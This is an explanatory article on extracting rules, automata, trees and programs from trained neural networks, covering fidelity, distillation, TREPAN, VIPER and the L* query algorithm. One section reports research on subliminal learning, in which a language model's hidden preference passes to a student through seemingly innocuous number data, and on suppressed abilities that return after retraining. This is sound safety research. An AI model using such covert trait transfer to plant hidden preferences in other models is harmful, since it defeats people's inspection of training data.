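# Extracting the algorithm a neural network has learned: modelling its behaviour or its internal states

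## What it means to extract an algorithm from a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The resulting network often does its task well, although nobody can say how. Algorithm extraction is the attempt to explain how. Researchers take a trained network, called the target network, and build from it an extracted model, which is a smaller or simpler model meant to represent the target network, such as a decision tree, a list of rules, a formula or a short program.

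The older name for most of this work is rule extraction. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) date the first method to 1988 in *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers on feedforward networks alone, in which signals pass once from input to output. Many of those papers are from the 1990s. Interest then declined but has recently returned, along with wider concern about networks that nobody can interpret.

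### Functions and algorithms

A function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. An algorithm is a series of steps that produces the output from the input, and one function can have many algorithms. The neuroscientist David Marr illustrated this with a cash register, an example that appears in the University of Edinburgh teaching notes *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The register's function is addition, and its algorithm is to add the rightmost digits first and carry whenever a sum exceeds 9. A register that counted upwards one penny at a time would print the same totals using a different algorithm.

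Suppose a network receives strings of 0s and 1s and accepts exactly those with an even number of 1s. It accepts 0110 and rejects 1000. One algorithm for this stores one bit, flips it at every 1, and accepts if the bit has its starting value when the string ends. Another counts the 1s, then checks whether the total is even. Both algorithms accept exactly the same strings, so we cannot distinguish them from inputs and outputs alone, however many we collect.

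The two algorithms still differ in how they handle long strings. The counting algorithm needs more storage as strings grow, and a counter that works only up to 20 will go wrong at the twenty-first 1. Flipping a bit is the same operation at the ten-thousandth symbol as at the tenth. Knowing which algorithm a network uses therefore often lets us predict where it will fail, which we couldn't do from its answers on short strings alone.

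### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network processes a string one symbol at a time. Between symbols it holds a vector of internal values, the hidden state, and two equations describe everything it does:

$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$ and $y_t = g(h_t)$.

Here $x_t$ is the symbol at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state after that symbol, and $y_t$ is the output. The weights determine the functions $f$ and $g$, which stay the same at every step. Anything the network retains about earlier symbols must be in $h_{t-1}$.

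Two hidden values, $a$ and $b$, are enough to build the bit-flipping algorithm by hand in this form. Both start at 0. At each symbol $x$, the network replaces $a$ with $a + b - x$ and $b$ with $x - a - b$, using the old values of $a$ and $b$ and turning any negative result into 0. It accepts when both are 0. The hidden state $(a, b)$ is (0, 1) after the string 1, (1, 0) after 10 and (0, 0) after 101, so the network accepts 101, which has an even number of 1s.

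Training alone can find a solution of this kind. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks to report, after every symbol, whether the number of 1s so far was even or odd. They trained only on short strings, up to ten symbols in one experiment, but the error also fell to zero on much longer strings, tested up to 10,000 symbols. This suggests the network had learned a procedure that can run for as long as symbols keep arriving, since fitting a smooth curve through the training examples would not explain the result.

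A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, has no such loop. It takes in the whole string at once and passes it through a fixed number of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions in the string, followed by a small feedforward network, which transforms each position separately. A transformer usually has far fewer layers than the string has symbols, so it cannot use a separate layer for each flip of the bit, but it can count. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that one layer is enough for the even-number-of-1s task, because attention can add up the 1s and the feedforward network can work out whether the total is odd or even. They also trained shallow transformers on a range of similar tasks and found that the networks learned parallel shortcuts, which tended to fail on strings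 of lengths absent from training. One would expect this of a counter whose feedforward network was trained only on small totals.

### Finite automata

The most common target of extraction from recurrent networks is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. Its definition consists of its states, the state it starts in, the next state for each state and symbol, and the states in which it accepts.

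The machine for the running example has two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, which is the accepting state. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it to the other. On the string 1011, the machine goes from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even and ends in Odd, so it correctly rejects the string, which has three 1s.

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) gives one definition that covers both automata and recurrent networks. Each has a set of states, a starting state, a rule for the next state and a rule for the output. If the set of states is finite and the output is yes or no, the definition describes a finite automaton. If the states are vectors of real numbers, it can describe a recurrent network. A network running on a computer also has finitely many states, because the computer stores each number with limited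 precision, but 100 hidden values of 32 bits each allow up to $2^{3200}$ combinations. Extracting an automaton means finding out how few of the distinctions between these states affect the network's behaviour.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk sets out, gives the smallest number of states a finite automaton needs to compute a given function. Call two strings equivalent if appending the same string to both always produces two strings with the same verdict. A finite automaton can compute the function if and only if the number of groups of equivalent strings is finite. The smallest such automaton is unique and has one state per group. In the example, strings with an even number of 1s form one group and strings with an odd number form the other, so the smallest automaton has two states.

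That smallest automaton depends only on the function, and a network may well use more states than it needs. The hand-built network above passes through three hidden states, two of which, (0, 1) and (1, 0), mean "odd". Van Rossem and Saxe read an automaton off a trained network's hidden states and found that it had far more than two states, but shrank to the two-state machine once they merged the redundant ones. Which automaton to call "the network's algorithm" depends on what one wants to know. Both give the same outputs, but the smaller one is easier to read, while the larger one is a better record of what happened inside the network.

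### Four levels of access

What an investigator can extract depends heavily on what they can observe, and it helps to keep four situations apart.

The least informative evidence about a network is a fixed table of strings that somebody else chose, along with whether the network accepted each one. If no string in the table has more than six 1s, we can't use it to distinguish a network that tracks whether the number of 1s is odd or even from one that does so only up to six 1s and rejects every string with more.

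An investigator who can choose the inputs can test the network on inputs with seven or eight 1s and see what it outputs. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik say the advantage of queries over ordinary examples is that an extraction method can use queries where it lacks information. The query algorithm L* relies on this kind of access to construct an automaton from a network's classifications of chosen strings.

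Hidden states can show that a network will treat two inputs alike whatever symbols follow, which no finite number of outputs can establish without some further assumption. In the hand-built network, the hidden state after 101 is exactly the one it started with. Since the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the next symbol, the network must treat 101 and the empty string alike from then on. Trained networks seldom produce such exact matches. Their hidden vectors may be close together without being equal, and the investigator then has to decide which ones to count as the same state. Some methods also overwrite a hidden value in the middle of a run to see how the output changes. This is called a causal intervention.

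The last level is the weights. Anyone who has them and knows the architecture can run the network on any input and record every hidden state, so this level includes the other three. But van Rossem and Saxe call the weights a "complete but poor representation" of the network. The hand-built example has only six weights in its update step (1, 1, −1, −1 for the old values and −1, 1 for the incoming symbol), yet they do not look much like a test for even numbers. Weights are also highly redundant, because reordering the hidden units, along with their connections, does not change what the network computes. A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ such orderings, all describing the same algorithm.

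### The classification of the 1990s

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the standard vocabulary for these differences. It sorts methods partly by "translucency", meaning how much of the network's interior a method uses.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box. They fit rules to its inputs and outputs, as one would fit a model to any other data, except that the network supplies the labels.

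Decompositional methods extract rules unit by unit, then combine them. Suppose a hidden unit in a feedforward network switches on when input 1 is present and input 2 is absent. The output unit switches on when that hidden unit is on and input 5 is present. Substituting the first rule into the second gives "if input 1 and not input 2 and input 5, then yes", which refers only to inputs and outputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that this procedure assumes each unit is more or less either on or off. Diederich (2008) notes in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines* that the basic search for rules at a single unit also grows exponentially with the number of inputs to that unit.

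Eclectic methods combine the two. They examine the units but produce rules that run directly from inputs to outputs.

The scheme suits feedforward networks better than recurrent ones. Methods that build an automaton from hidden states treat the hidden vector as a whole instead of deriving a rule for each unit. A later revision of the taxonomy added a fourth class, "compositional", for these methods. In Jacobsson's (2006) survey, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, all but one of the methods for recurrent networks fell into that class, so the label did little to distinguish them. The scheme also puts methods that learn from a fixed table of outputs in the same class as methods that choose their own queries, though the difference between them can be large.

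Two categories, behavioural and internal extraction, are enough for most purposes. Behavioural extraction, also called pedagogical, builds the extracted model using only the target network's inputs and outputs. Internal extraction also uses the network's hidden states or weights, and includes the decompositional, eclectic and compositional classes.

### Fidelity and accuracy

An extracted model can be scored on accuracy or fidelity, which are easy to confuse. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the extracted model gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target network, right or wrong.

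One of Craven and Shavlik's experiments shows the difference between accuracy on a task and agreement with the network. They extracted decision trees from networks trained to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The networks were right on 90.6% of test examples and the trees on 87.6%, but the trees agreed with the networks on only 85.7%. The task has two possible answers, so wherever tree and network disagree, exactly one of them is right. It follows that the trees were wrong where the networks were right on about 8.7% of the examples, and right where the networks were wrong on about 5.7%. That 5.7% is a gain if the aim is to find promoters, but it counts as error if the aim is to learn what the networks do.

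If a network makes mistakes, a faithful model of it has to make the same ones. Jacobsson compares a faulty network to a sick patient. An extraction method that aims for accuracy on the task is like an instrument that describes how the patient would be if healthy, which is of little use to a doctor.

Both numbers also depend on the test inputs. A network might handle the even-number-of-1s task perfectly up to 20 symbols and reject every longer string. The two-state automaton would agree with it on 100% of strings of up to 20 symbols, but on only about 50% of random 40-symbol strings, because half of those have an even number of 1s and the network rejects them anyway. The automaton's accuracy would be perfect at every length. Each fidelity figure is correct for the set of strings it describes, but testing all strings of length 40 would take about a trillion runs.

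Accuracy has the same problem. Suppose a different task requires accepting only strings that contain no 0s. Among random strings of 20 symbols, about one in a million qualifies. An extracted model that rejects everything will score above 99.9999% for accuracy, and for fidelity too if the target network is correct, even though it has captured nothing about the task. On a test set in which half the strings qualify, it scores 50%. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

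### What an extracted model is for

The most common reason to extract a model is inspection, where a person reads the model to understand the network. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used extracted automata to study why extraction works better on recurrent networks whose training continued after they had mastered the task. They found that the extra training compressed the networks' internal state space. Inspection needs a model that is small as well as faithful, since, as Diederich remarks, a very large set of rules explains little or nothing. These two requirements often conflict.

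Verification requires more, because it aims to show that a network meets a specification, for instance before the network goes into a safety-critical system. One can check an automaton or a rule set exhaustively, but a proof about it holds for the network only where the two agree, and a fidelity score on a sample does not establish that they agree everywhere. Diederich puts rule extraction "about half-way to software verification" because it lets one compare the rules with the specification but does not prove that the network obeys the rules.

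Finding errors is a more modest goal and needs no such guarantee. An input on which the extracted model and the target network disagree is a counterexample, and it can reveal a fault in either one. Often the extracted model is too crude, but sometimes it is right about the task and the network is wrong. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), counterexamples of this second kind pointed to incorrect patterns that the networks had learned without anyone noticing.

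Researchers who use a network for scientific discovery train it on data about, say, proteins or patients, and hope the extracted model will reveal a regularity in the data that nobody had noticed. Jacobsson observes that accuracy matters most in this case, since a model that improves on the network is welcome. For anyone who wants to understand or check the network itself, fidelity is more important.

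## Imitating a network's outputs on sampled inputs

The simplest kind of behavioural extraction is imitation. Researchers sample inputs, run the target network on each, and fit a new model to the resulting input-output pairs. They usually call the target network the teacher and the extracted model the student. Because the teacher supplies the labels, they can generate almost unlimited examples, including ones whose correct answer nobody knows. They still have to choose which inputs to sample, how much of each output to record, and what form the student should take.

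### Soft outputs and the distillation loss

A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a score for each class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_j$ is the logit for class $j$, its probability is

$p_j(\tau) = \dfrac{e^{z_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/\tau}}$.

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1, and raising it spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. A hard label records only the most probable class, while a soft output records all the probabilities.

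Suppose a network must choose between cat, dog and rabbit, and we show it pictures of two cats, the second with long ears.

| Logits (cat, dog, rabbit) | Hard label | Probabilities at $\tau = 1$ | Probabilities at $\tau = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture: 8, 4, 0 | cat | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Second picture: 8, 0, 4 | cat | 0.982, 0.0003, 0.018 | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 |

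The hard labels are identical, but the soft outputs show that the network treats the first cat as somewhat dog-like and the second as somewhat rabbit-like. They therefore reveal something about how it separates all three classes.

Knowledge distillation trains a student on these soft outputs. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, give the standard loss, which Hinton and colleagues proposed in 2015:

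$L_{KD} = -\tau^2 \sum_j p_j^{\text{teacher}}(\tau)\, \log p_j^{\text{student}}(\tau)$.

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose a student gets the first picture slightly wrong, with logits of 8, 0, 4 instead of 8, 4, 0. With hard labels, its loss would be 0.018, the same as a perfect copy's. The distillation loss at $\tau = 1$ is 0.164 for this student and 0.093 for a perfect copy, and at $\tau = 4$ it is 15.8 and 13.3. Raising the temperature therefore makes the student's mistake about dogs and rabbits count for much more. At very high temperatures the loss behaves like the squared difference between the logits, so every class matters equally. A moderate temperature suits a small student better, because the student can use its limited capacity on the teacher's most probable classes.

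Developers often add a second term that rewards the student for matching the true labels. This term helps accuracy but works against fidelity, and Stanton and colleagues left it out of their main experiments.

Distillation produces something a person can read only if the student is a readable model, such as a decision tree, rather than a smaller neural network.

### TREPAN: asking for more labels where data run thin

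A decision tree classifies an input by a series of tests, each of which sends it down one branch or another until it reaches a leaf with a class label. Algorithms that grow trees from a fixed dataset run short of examples near the bottom, because every test divides the data. One of the datasets in Craven and Shavlik's 1996 experiments held records of 303 heart patients. After three even splits, fewer than 40 patients remain in each branch, which is little evidence on which to choose the next test. Their algorithm, TREPAN, fills the gap with queries to the network:

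1. Run the network on its own training examples and replace their labels with its outputs. Estimate from the same examples how the values of each input feature are distributed.
2. Start from a tree with a single leaf. In each round, expand the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive there. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04, so it comes before one that receives 10% with 70% fidelity, which scores 0.03.
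3. If fewer than 1,000 examples have reached the leaf, invent more. TREPAN draws a random value for each feature, subject to the tests on the path to that leaf, and the network labels the result.
4. Find the single test that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by adding conditions. The result can be an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold".
5. Create a new leaf for each outcome of the test, and query the network again to see whether the leaf needs further work. It doesn't if, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs that reach it belong to one class.
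6. Stop when no leaf needs expanding or the tree has 15 tests.

Fidelity was 94.1% on the heart data, 95.9% on congressional voting records and 92.4% on finding protein-coding regions in DNA, all higher than on the promoter task. The trees were also small, averaging 10 tests for protein-coding regions. On the same task, C4.5, a standard algorithm that learned directly from the data, produced trees with 155 tests and was slightly less accurate (90.3% against 91.4%).

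TREPAN draws each feature separately, so an invented patient can have a combination of values that no real patient would. Some of the tree's 15 tests may therefore describe how the network handles impossible patients. The form of the student is another limitation. In the even-number-of-1s task, no single symbol gives any clue to the answer, so a search that starts with the best one-symbol test has no basis for choosing one. A tree of one-symbol tests needs 1,024 leaves to classify all ten-symbol strings correctly, while an automaton needs only two states.

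### VIPER: labels for the states the student visits

Sampling is harder when the network plays a game or controls a machine, because each action affects the next input. If we fit a tree to recordings of the network's play, the tree will eventually make a mistake and reach a situation that isn't in the recordings. It wasn't trained on what to do there, so one mistake can lead to many.

An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, deals with this by letting the student play. It records the states the student reaches, labels each with the action the teacher would have taken, adds these pairs to the dataset and trains the student again. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, adapted the procedure to decision trees and called the result VIPER. Its main addition is a weight for each state $s$:

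$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s, a)$.

$V(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards if the player follows the teacher. $Q(s, a)$ is the expected total if the player takes action $a$ first and then follows the teacher. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by making the worst possible move. In the video game Pong, it is close to zero while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. In each round, VIPER resamples the accumulated data in proportion to these weights and trains a new tree. After the last round, it keeps the best tree from all the rounds.

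This requires more than the teacher's chosen actions. Some networks compute $Q$ directly. For those that don't, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability the network gives each action, which is also a soft output.

On Pong, VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 games and extracted a tree of 769 nodes that won every point, as the teacher network did. DAGGER needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to get the same score. The network took the screen as input, whereas the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. So the tree can describe which moves the network makes, but it cannot describe how the network computes them.

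The policy VIPER extracts need not even make the same moves as its teacher, because VIPER is designed to maximise reward rather than fidelity. Bastani and colleagues construct a small task in which a policy that copies the teacher at all but one step earns nothing, while another that almost never copies the teacher earns nearly the maximum reward.

The trees VIPER produces can be verified. For a simplified Pong, the tree had 31 nodes, and a solver checked it against every possible starting position in under five seconds. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. After the researchers added one node, the solver proved that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail in that situation, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it failed in others. The proof covers only the tree, so it is useful to someone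 who will run the tree in place of the network.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that these tree policies perform poorly when no tree approximates the teacher well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees were not the best available for their size. The trees can also be too large to read. For a simulated running robot, the tree scored nearly as well as the network (4,014 against 4,189) but had 9,757 nodes.

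### Students that could match their teacher but don't

A tree may disagree with a network because it cannot represent what the network does. Stanton and colleagues excluded this explanation by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher, so that copying the teacher's weights would produce a perfect student. They measured fidelity on test images.

Matching a teacher network's outputs worked on an easy task, classifying handwritten digits. The teacher was a small network trained on only 200 digits, and it classified about 85% of test digits correctly. After training on up to 700,000 further images that the teacher had labelled, the student agreed with it on more than 99% of the test set, including digits the teacher got wrong.

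By contrast, agreement stayed below 80% for ResNet-56, a larger image network, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. Adding 50,000 synthetic images did not raise it to 80%. The researchers then examined the possible causes.

Limited capacity did not explain the mismatch, since the student was the same size as the teacher, and larger students were hardly any better at matching a group of teachers. The same problem occurred with a different type of image network, a much larger image collection, and film reviews.

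Another possibility was that the student saw the wrong inputs, so that many different students would fit the teacher's labels equally well. With a group of five networks as the teacher, the best way of altering and blending the training images gave 86% agreement, against 84.5% for simple crops and flips at the same temperature. Training the student on new photographs that the teacher had never seen also helped only a little. More varied inputs do narrow the range of students that fit the labels, but most of the disagreement with the teacher remained.

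The main cause was a failure of optimisation, because training did not find a student that matched the teacher even on the training images. In a simplified experiment with a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. Training settled on a poor solution when the teacher's weights made up 25% or less of the mixture, but agreement rose to nearly 100% when they made up 37.5%. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights made no difference (77.1% agreement on test images, against 77.2% for a random start).

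As a control, they trained some students to imitate a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher almost as much as its own students did. Two good classifiers agree on many inputs because both are right. High fidelity is therefore evidence of copying only if it exceeds what an unrelated model of similar accuracy would reach.

More recent work has mostly confirmed the gap. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that on small datasets, the students that gained most from distillation were also the most faithful, though none reached 100% fidelity. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distilled language models have higher fidelity than ordinarily trained ones, but that fidelity is only weakly related to student performance.

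Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, compared the word combinations that the teacher's and student's outputs depend on. They masked words in a prompt and recorded each model's score for the correct answer. For example, the interaction between "green" and "hand" is the score with both words, minus the score with each word alone, plus the score with neither. It is large if the model treats "green hand" as an idiom for a beginner. They then measured the overlap between the strongest tenth of all interactions in the teacher and in the student. The overlap was about 20–22% before distillation and 21–32% afterwards, depending on the models and the method. Two random selections would overlap by 10%. Distillation made the students' interactions more like the teacher's, but most of the strongest ones still differed.

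### What outputs pass on without showing it

Imitation can also transfer traits that nobody would find by reading the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a language model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then train a second copy of the same model, which never sees the instruction, on the remaining responses. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names cats more often than it did before training.

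Cloud and colleagues explained this by the shared starting weights. The argument needs only a little calculus. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared weights and $\theta_0 + \epsilon\Delta$ the teacher's weights after a small change. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $\epsilon J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one training step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta\epsilon J^{T}J\Delta$. The component of this step along the teacher's own change is proportional to

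$\Delta^{T}J^{T}J\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only a single small step, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that it doesn't show that the alignment lasts through a full training run.

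Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the instruction to love cats has roughly the effect of adding one fixed vector to the teacher's hidden states, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. The same vector has a different effect in another model, which would explain why traits rarely transfer between different models.

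The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, but was only 12.9% without that instruction. They saw no effect when they trained all the weights instead of a small add-on to them. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) got transfer when they trained all the weights, so the add-on is not essential.

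Tang and colleagues also found that shared starting weights help a great deal but are not necessary. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control, and the median rise among these students was 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, only 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports much weaker transfer across models. The gap between same-model and cross-model pairs was less consistent when students trained on the teacher's full probabilities, but those include probabilities for the animals' names. With the names removed, almost nothing passed from a small model to a larger one.

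A second result from 2025 seems to conflict with the first. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied how to remove unwanted abilities from a model. Existing methods tend to suppress an ability without deleting it, and a little further training brings it back. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a reference model on English and Korean and a second model on English alone. They then trained two student models to match the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights.

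Both students matched their teacher almost perfectly, so the optimisation trouble that Stanton and colleagues met did not arise. The researchers then trained both on Korean text. The student that had started from the reference model learned Korean quickly, while the other was about as slow as a model that had never seen the language. The same happened with arithmetic, and the pattern largely held when the teacher's ability had been suppressed rather than never learned. Two networks can therefore have nearly identical outputs but differ in what they learn quickly from further training.

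The two findings are better explained by the student's starting weights and by what affects the teacher's outputs than by a rule that preferences pass through outputs and abilities don't. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites experiments in which abilities passed too. The preference for cats was active in the teacher and slightly altered the numbers it wrote. The student had the same starting weights, so a small change to them could produce the same preference. A suppressed ability has little effect on the teacher's outputs, and a student with random weights has no suppressed Korean ability to recover. The student that relearned Korean quickly hadn't acquired it from its teacher. It had the ability from the start, and imitation had only trained it to suppress it.

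Two further results fit this account. Lee and colleagues made intermediate starting points by mixing the suppressed model's weights with random noise, and the more noise they added, the harder it was to restore the ability. In one set of experiments by Tang and colleagues, fully trained teachers passed almost nothing to students taken from the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. However, distillation does not stop a student from learning what the teacher still displays. In the arithmetic experiments, the suppression method that left the teacher best able to multiply and divide also gave the weakest results after distillation.

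### Programs written by language models

Trees are readable only when they are small, and many procedures are much shorter as programs than as trees. Searching for a program that fits a set of input-output pairs used to be practical only for very simple programs. Language models can now propose candidates directly, and running each one shows how often it reproduces the network's outputs.

The most direct test on neural networks so far comes from medicine. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model had to write substitutes for 32 models that predict patient outcomes. It could query the models but not look inside them. It typically took 16 minutes and 12 calls to a calculation tool. Its substitutes were closer to the originals than a human analyst's in 28 of the 32 cases. They were least faithful for the neural networks, where the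 average error was 0.269 in log-odds, against 0.126 overall. An error of 0.269 changes the odds by a factor of about 1.3, so a predicted risk of 50% could come out as 57%. The researchers had expected tree-based models to be the hardest to imitate.

Results are more modest when the target is a large language model. In *Learning Interpretable Code Explanations of LLM Behavior*, a student project at Stanford, Tey and Jiang asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether to buy a house, given its cost, floor area and distance from a school. Their program answers yes if the house costs under $150,000, has more than 1,000 square feet and is more than 0.2 from the school. It matched 87% of Gemini's answers on new cases, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often Gemini said no. They also asked Gemini to choose its favourite of two numbers, and their program for this task, which always picks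 the second number, matched 72% of its answers.

Tey and Jiang also tested recovery of 11 hidden programs whose code they knew. Given 100 examples of each, a small model trained by trial and error wrote programs that passed 91% of new tests on average. An agent that had to choose its own inputs reached 61%, up from 28% before training. Tey and Jiang attribute the difference to the difficulty of choosing good inputs, which may well be right, but the two set-ups also used different language models, and only the first trained on the programs it had to recover.

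Larger tests of this skill use ordinary programs as targets, so they measure the extraction method but not how well it works on networks. *CodeARC* (2025) has 1,114 hidden functions and lets the agent call a tool that searches for counterexamples. *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?* (2025) includes 46 formal languages, and the model can submit a string to learn whether the language allows it. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) starts from a correct program for a visual puzzle and has a language model edit it until it reproduces a wrong answer that a person or an AI gave. The edits are a hypothesis about where the reasoning went wrong, though different edits could produce the same mistake. Language models can also write programs that imitate a network's internal parts, as in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026), where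 Python code replaces some of the attention steps.

*Trace2ST* (2026) shows how a program can fit all the data and still be wrong. A language model wrote programs to imitate industrial controllers, working only from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Of 47 programs, 43 reproduced their recordings exactly, and average agreement on new recordings was 94%. In a preliminary trial, however, one program that fitted its recording perfectly agreed with the controller only 70% of the time on new data. The controller's timer was set to 1.5 seconds and the program's to 1 second. Both values fitted because the recording showed only that the timer had to exceed some minimum. An input that kept the timer running for 1.2 seconds would have distinguished them.

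## Learning an automaton by querying the network

The wrong timer setting went unnoticed because the recording contained no input that would expose it. An investigator who can query the network can search for such inputs. For finite automata, the standard method is L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* selects strings, builds an automaton from whether the network accepts or rejects them, and revises the automaton whenever it and the network are found to classify a string differently.

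### Membership and equivalence queries

L* uses two kinds of query, which *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines for learning problems in general. In a membership query, the learner asks whether the target accepts a chosen string. In an equivalence query, it asks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the target on every string. If the automaton doesn't, the reply includes a counterexample.

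The counterexamples are essential. Suppose a network accepts a single password of 40 binary symbols and rejects every other string. An automaton with 42 states can do the same. Angluin proved that if equivalence queries return only yes or no, finding such an automaton can take $2^{40} - 1$ queries, about a trillion, because each reply may rule out only one candidate. If the queries also return counterexamples, one query is enough to find the password, because it is the only counterexample to an automaton that rejects everything. In general, the running time of L* is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

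### The observation table

L* records the results of its membership queries in a table. Each row stands for a prefix and each column for a suffix, and each cell shows whether the network accepts the prefix followed by the suffix. The upper part of the table holds prefixes that may represent states. The lower part holds each of those prefixes with one more symbol added, which L* needs to work out the transitions. At the start, the empty string is the only prefix in the upper part and the only suffix.

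Before L* can read an automaton from the table, the table must pass two checks:

- It is closed if every row in the lower part also appears in the upper part. If one doesn't, some transition leads to a state that the upper part lacks, so L* moves that prefix up.
- It is consistent if any two upper prefixes with the same row still have matching rows after the same symbol is added to both. If they don't, L* adds a column for the suffix that separates them.

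The automaton then has one state for each distinct row in the upper part. It starts in the row of the empty string, and a state is accepting if the network accepts its prefix. Reading a symbol leads from a prefix's row to the row of that prefix plus the symbol. Closure guarantees that this row is also a state, and consistency guarantees that prefixes with the same row lead to the same state.

Take a network that accepts exactly the strings with an even number of 1s. L* first queries the empty string (accepted), 0 (accepted) and 1 (rejected). The table is not closed, because the upper part has no rejecting row. L* moves 1 up and queries 10 and 11:

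| Part of table | Prefix | Accepted with nothing added? |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | (empty) | yes |
| Upper | 1 | no |
| Lower | 0 | yes |
| Lower | 10 | no |
| Lower | 11 | yes |

The table is now closed and consistent. Its two upper rows are the states Even and Odd. The rows for 0 and 10 show that a 0 leaves the state unchanged, and those for 1 and 11 show that a 1 switches it. L* has found the two-state automaton after five membership queries, and one equivalence query confirms it.

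Now suppose the network handles strings with up to two 1s correctly but rejects every string with more. None of the five strings above has more than two 1s, so L* gets the same table and proposes the same automaton. This time the equivalence query returns a counterexample, such as 1111, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects.

In the version of the algorithm given in the lecture notes *L* Algorithm*, the counterexample and all its prefixes join the upper part of the table. The network rejects both 1 and 111, so they have the same row. But adding another 1 gives 11, which it accepts, and 1111, which it rejects. L* therefore adds a column for the suffix 1. The empty string and 11 still share a row, but the rows for 1 and 111 now differ, so L* adds a column for the suffix 11 as well. The upper part then looks like this:

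| Prefix | Nothing added | 1 added | 11 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | yes | no | yes |
| 1 | no | yes | no |
| 11 | yes | no | no |
| 111 | no | no | no |
| 1111 | no | no | no |

There are four distinct rows, for strings with no 1s, one 1, two 1s, and more than two. The resulting four-state automaton exactly describes the faulty network. Finding it took 23 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

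### States defined by behaviour

L* works because of the Myhill–Nerode theorem. By this theorem, two prefixes lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when, for every continuation, appending it to either prefix gives the same verdict. If an automaton has separate states for two such prefixes, merging those states changes no verdict, so the smallest automaton has only one. Marzouk notes that classical methods for identifying automata rely heavily on this idea.

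A complete row would be infinitely long because it would need a column for every possible suffix, so L* uses only a few columns. Different rows prove that two prefixes belong to different states, but equal rows mean only that no suffix tried so far has separated them. In the example, the empty string and 11 had equal rows until L* added the third column.

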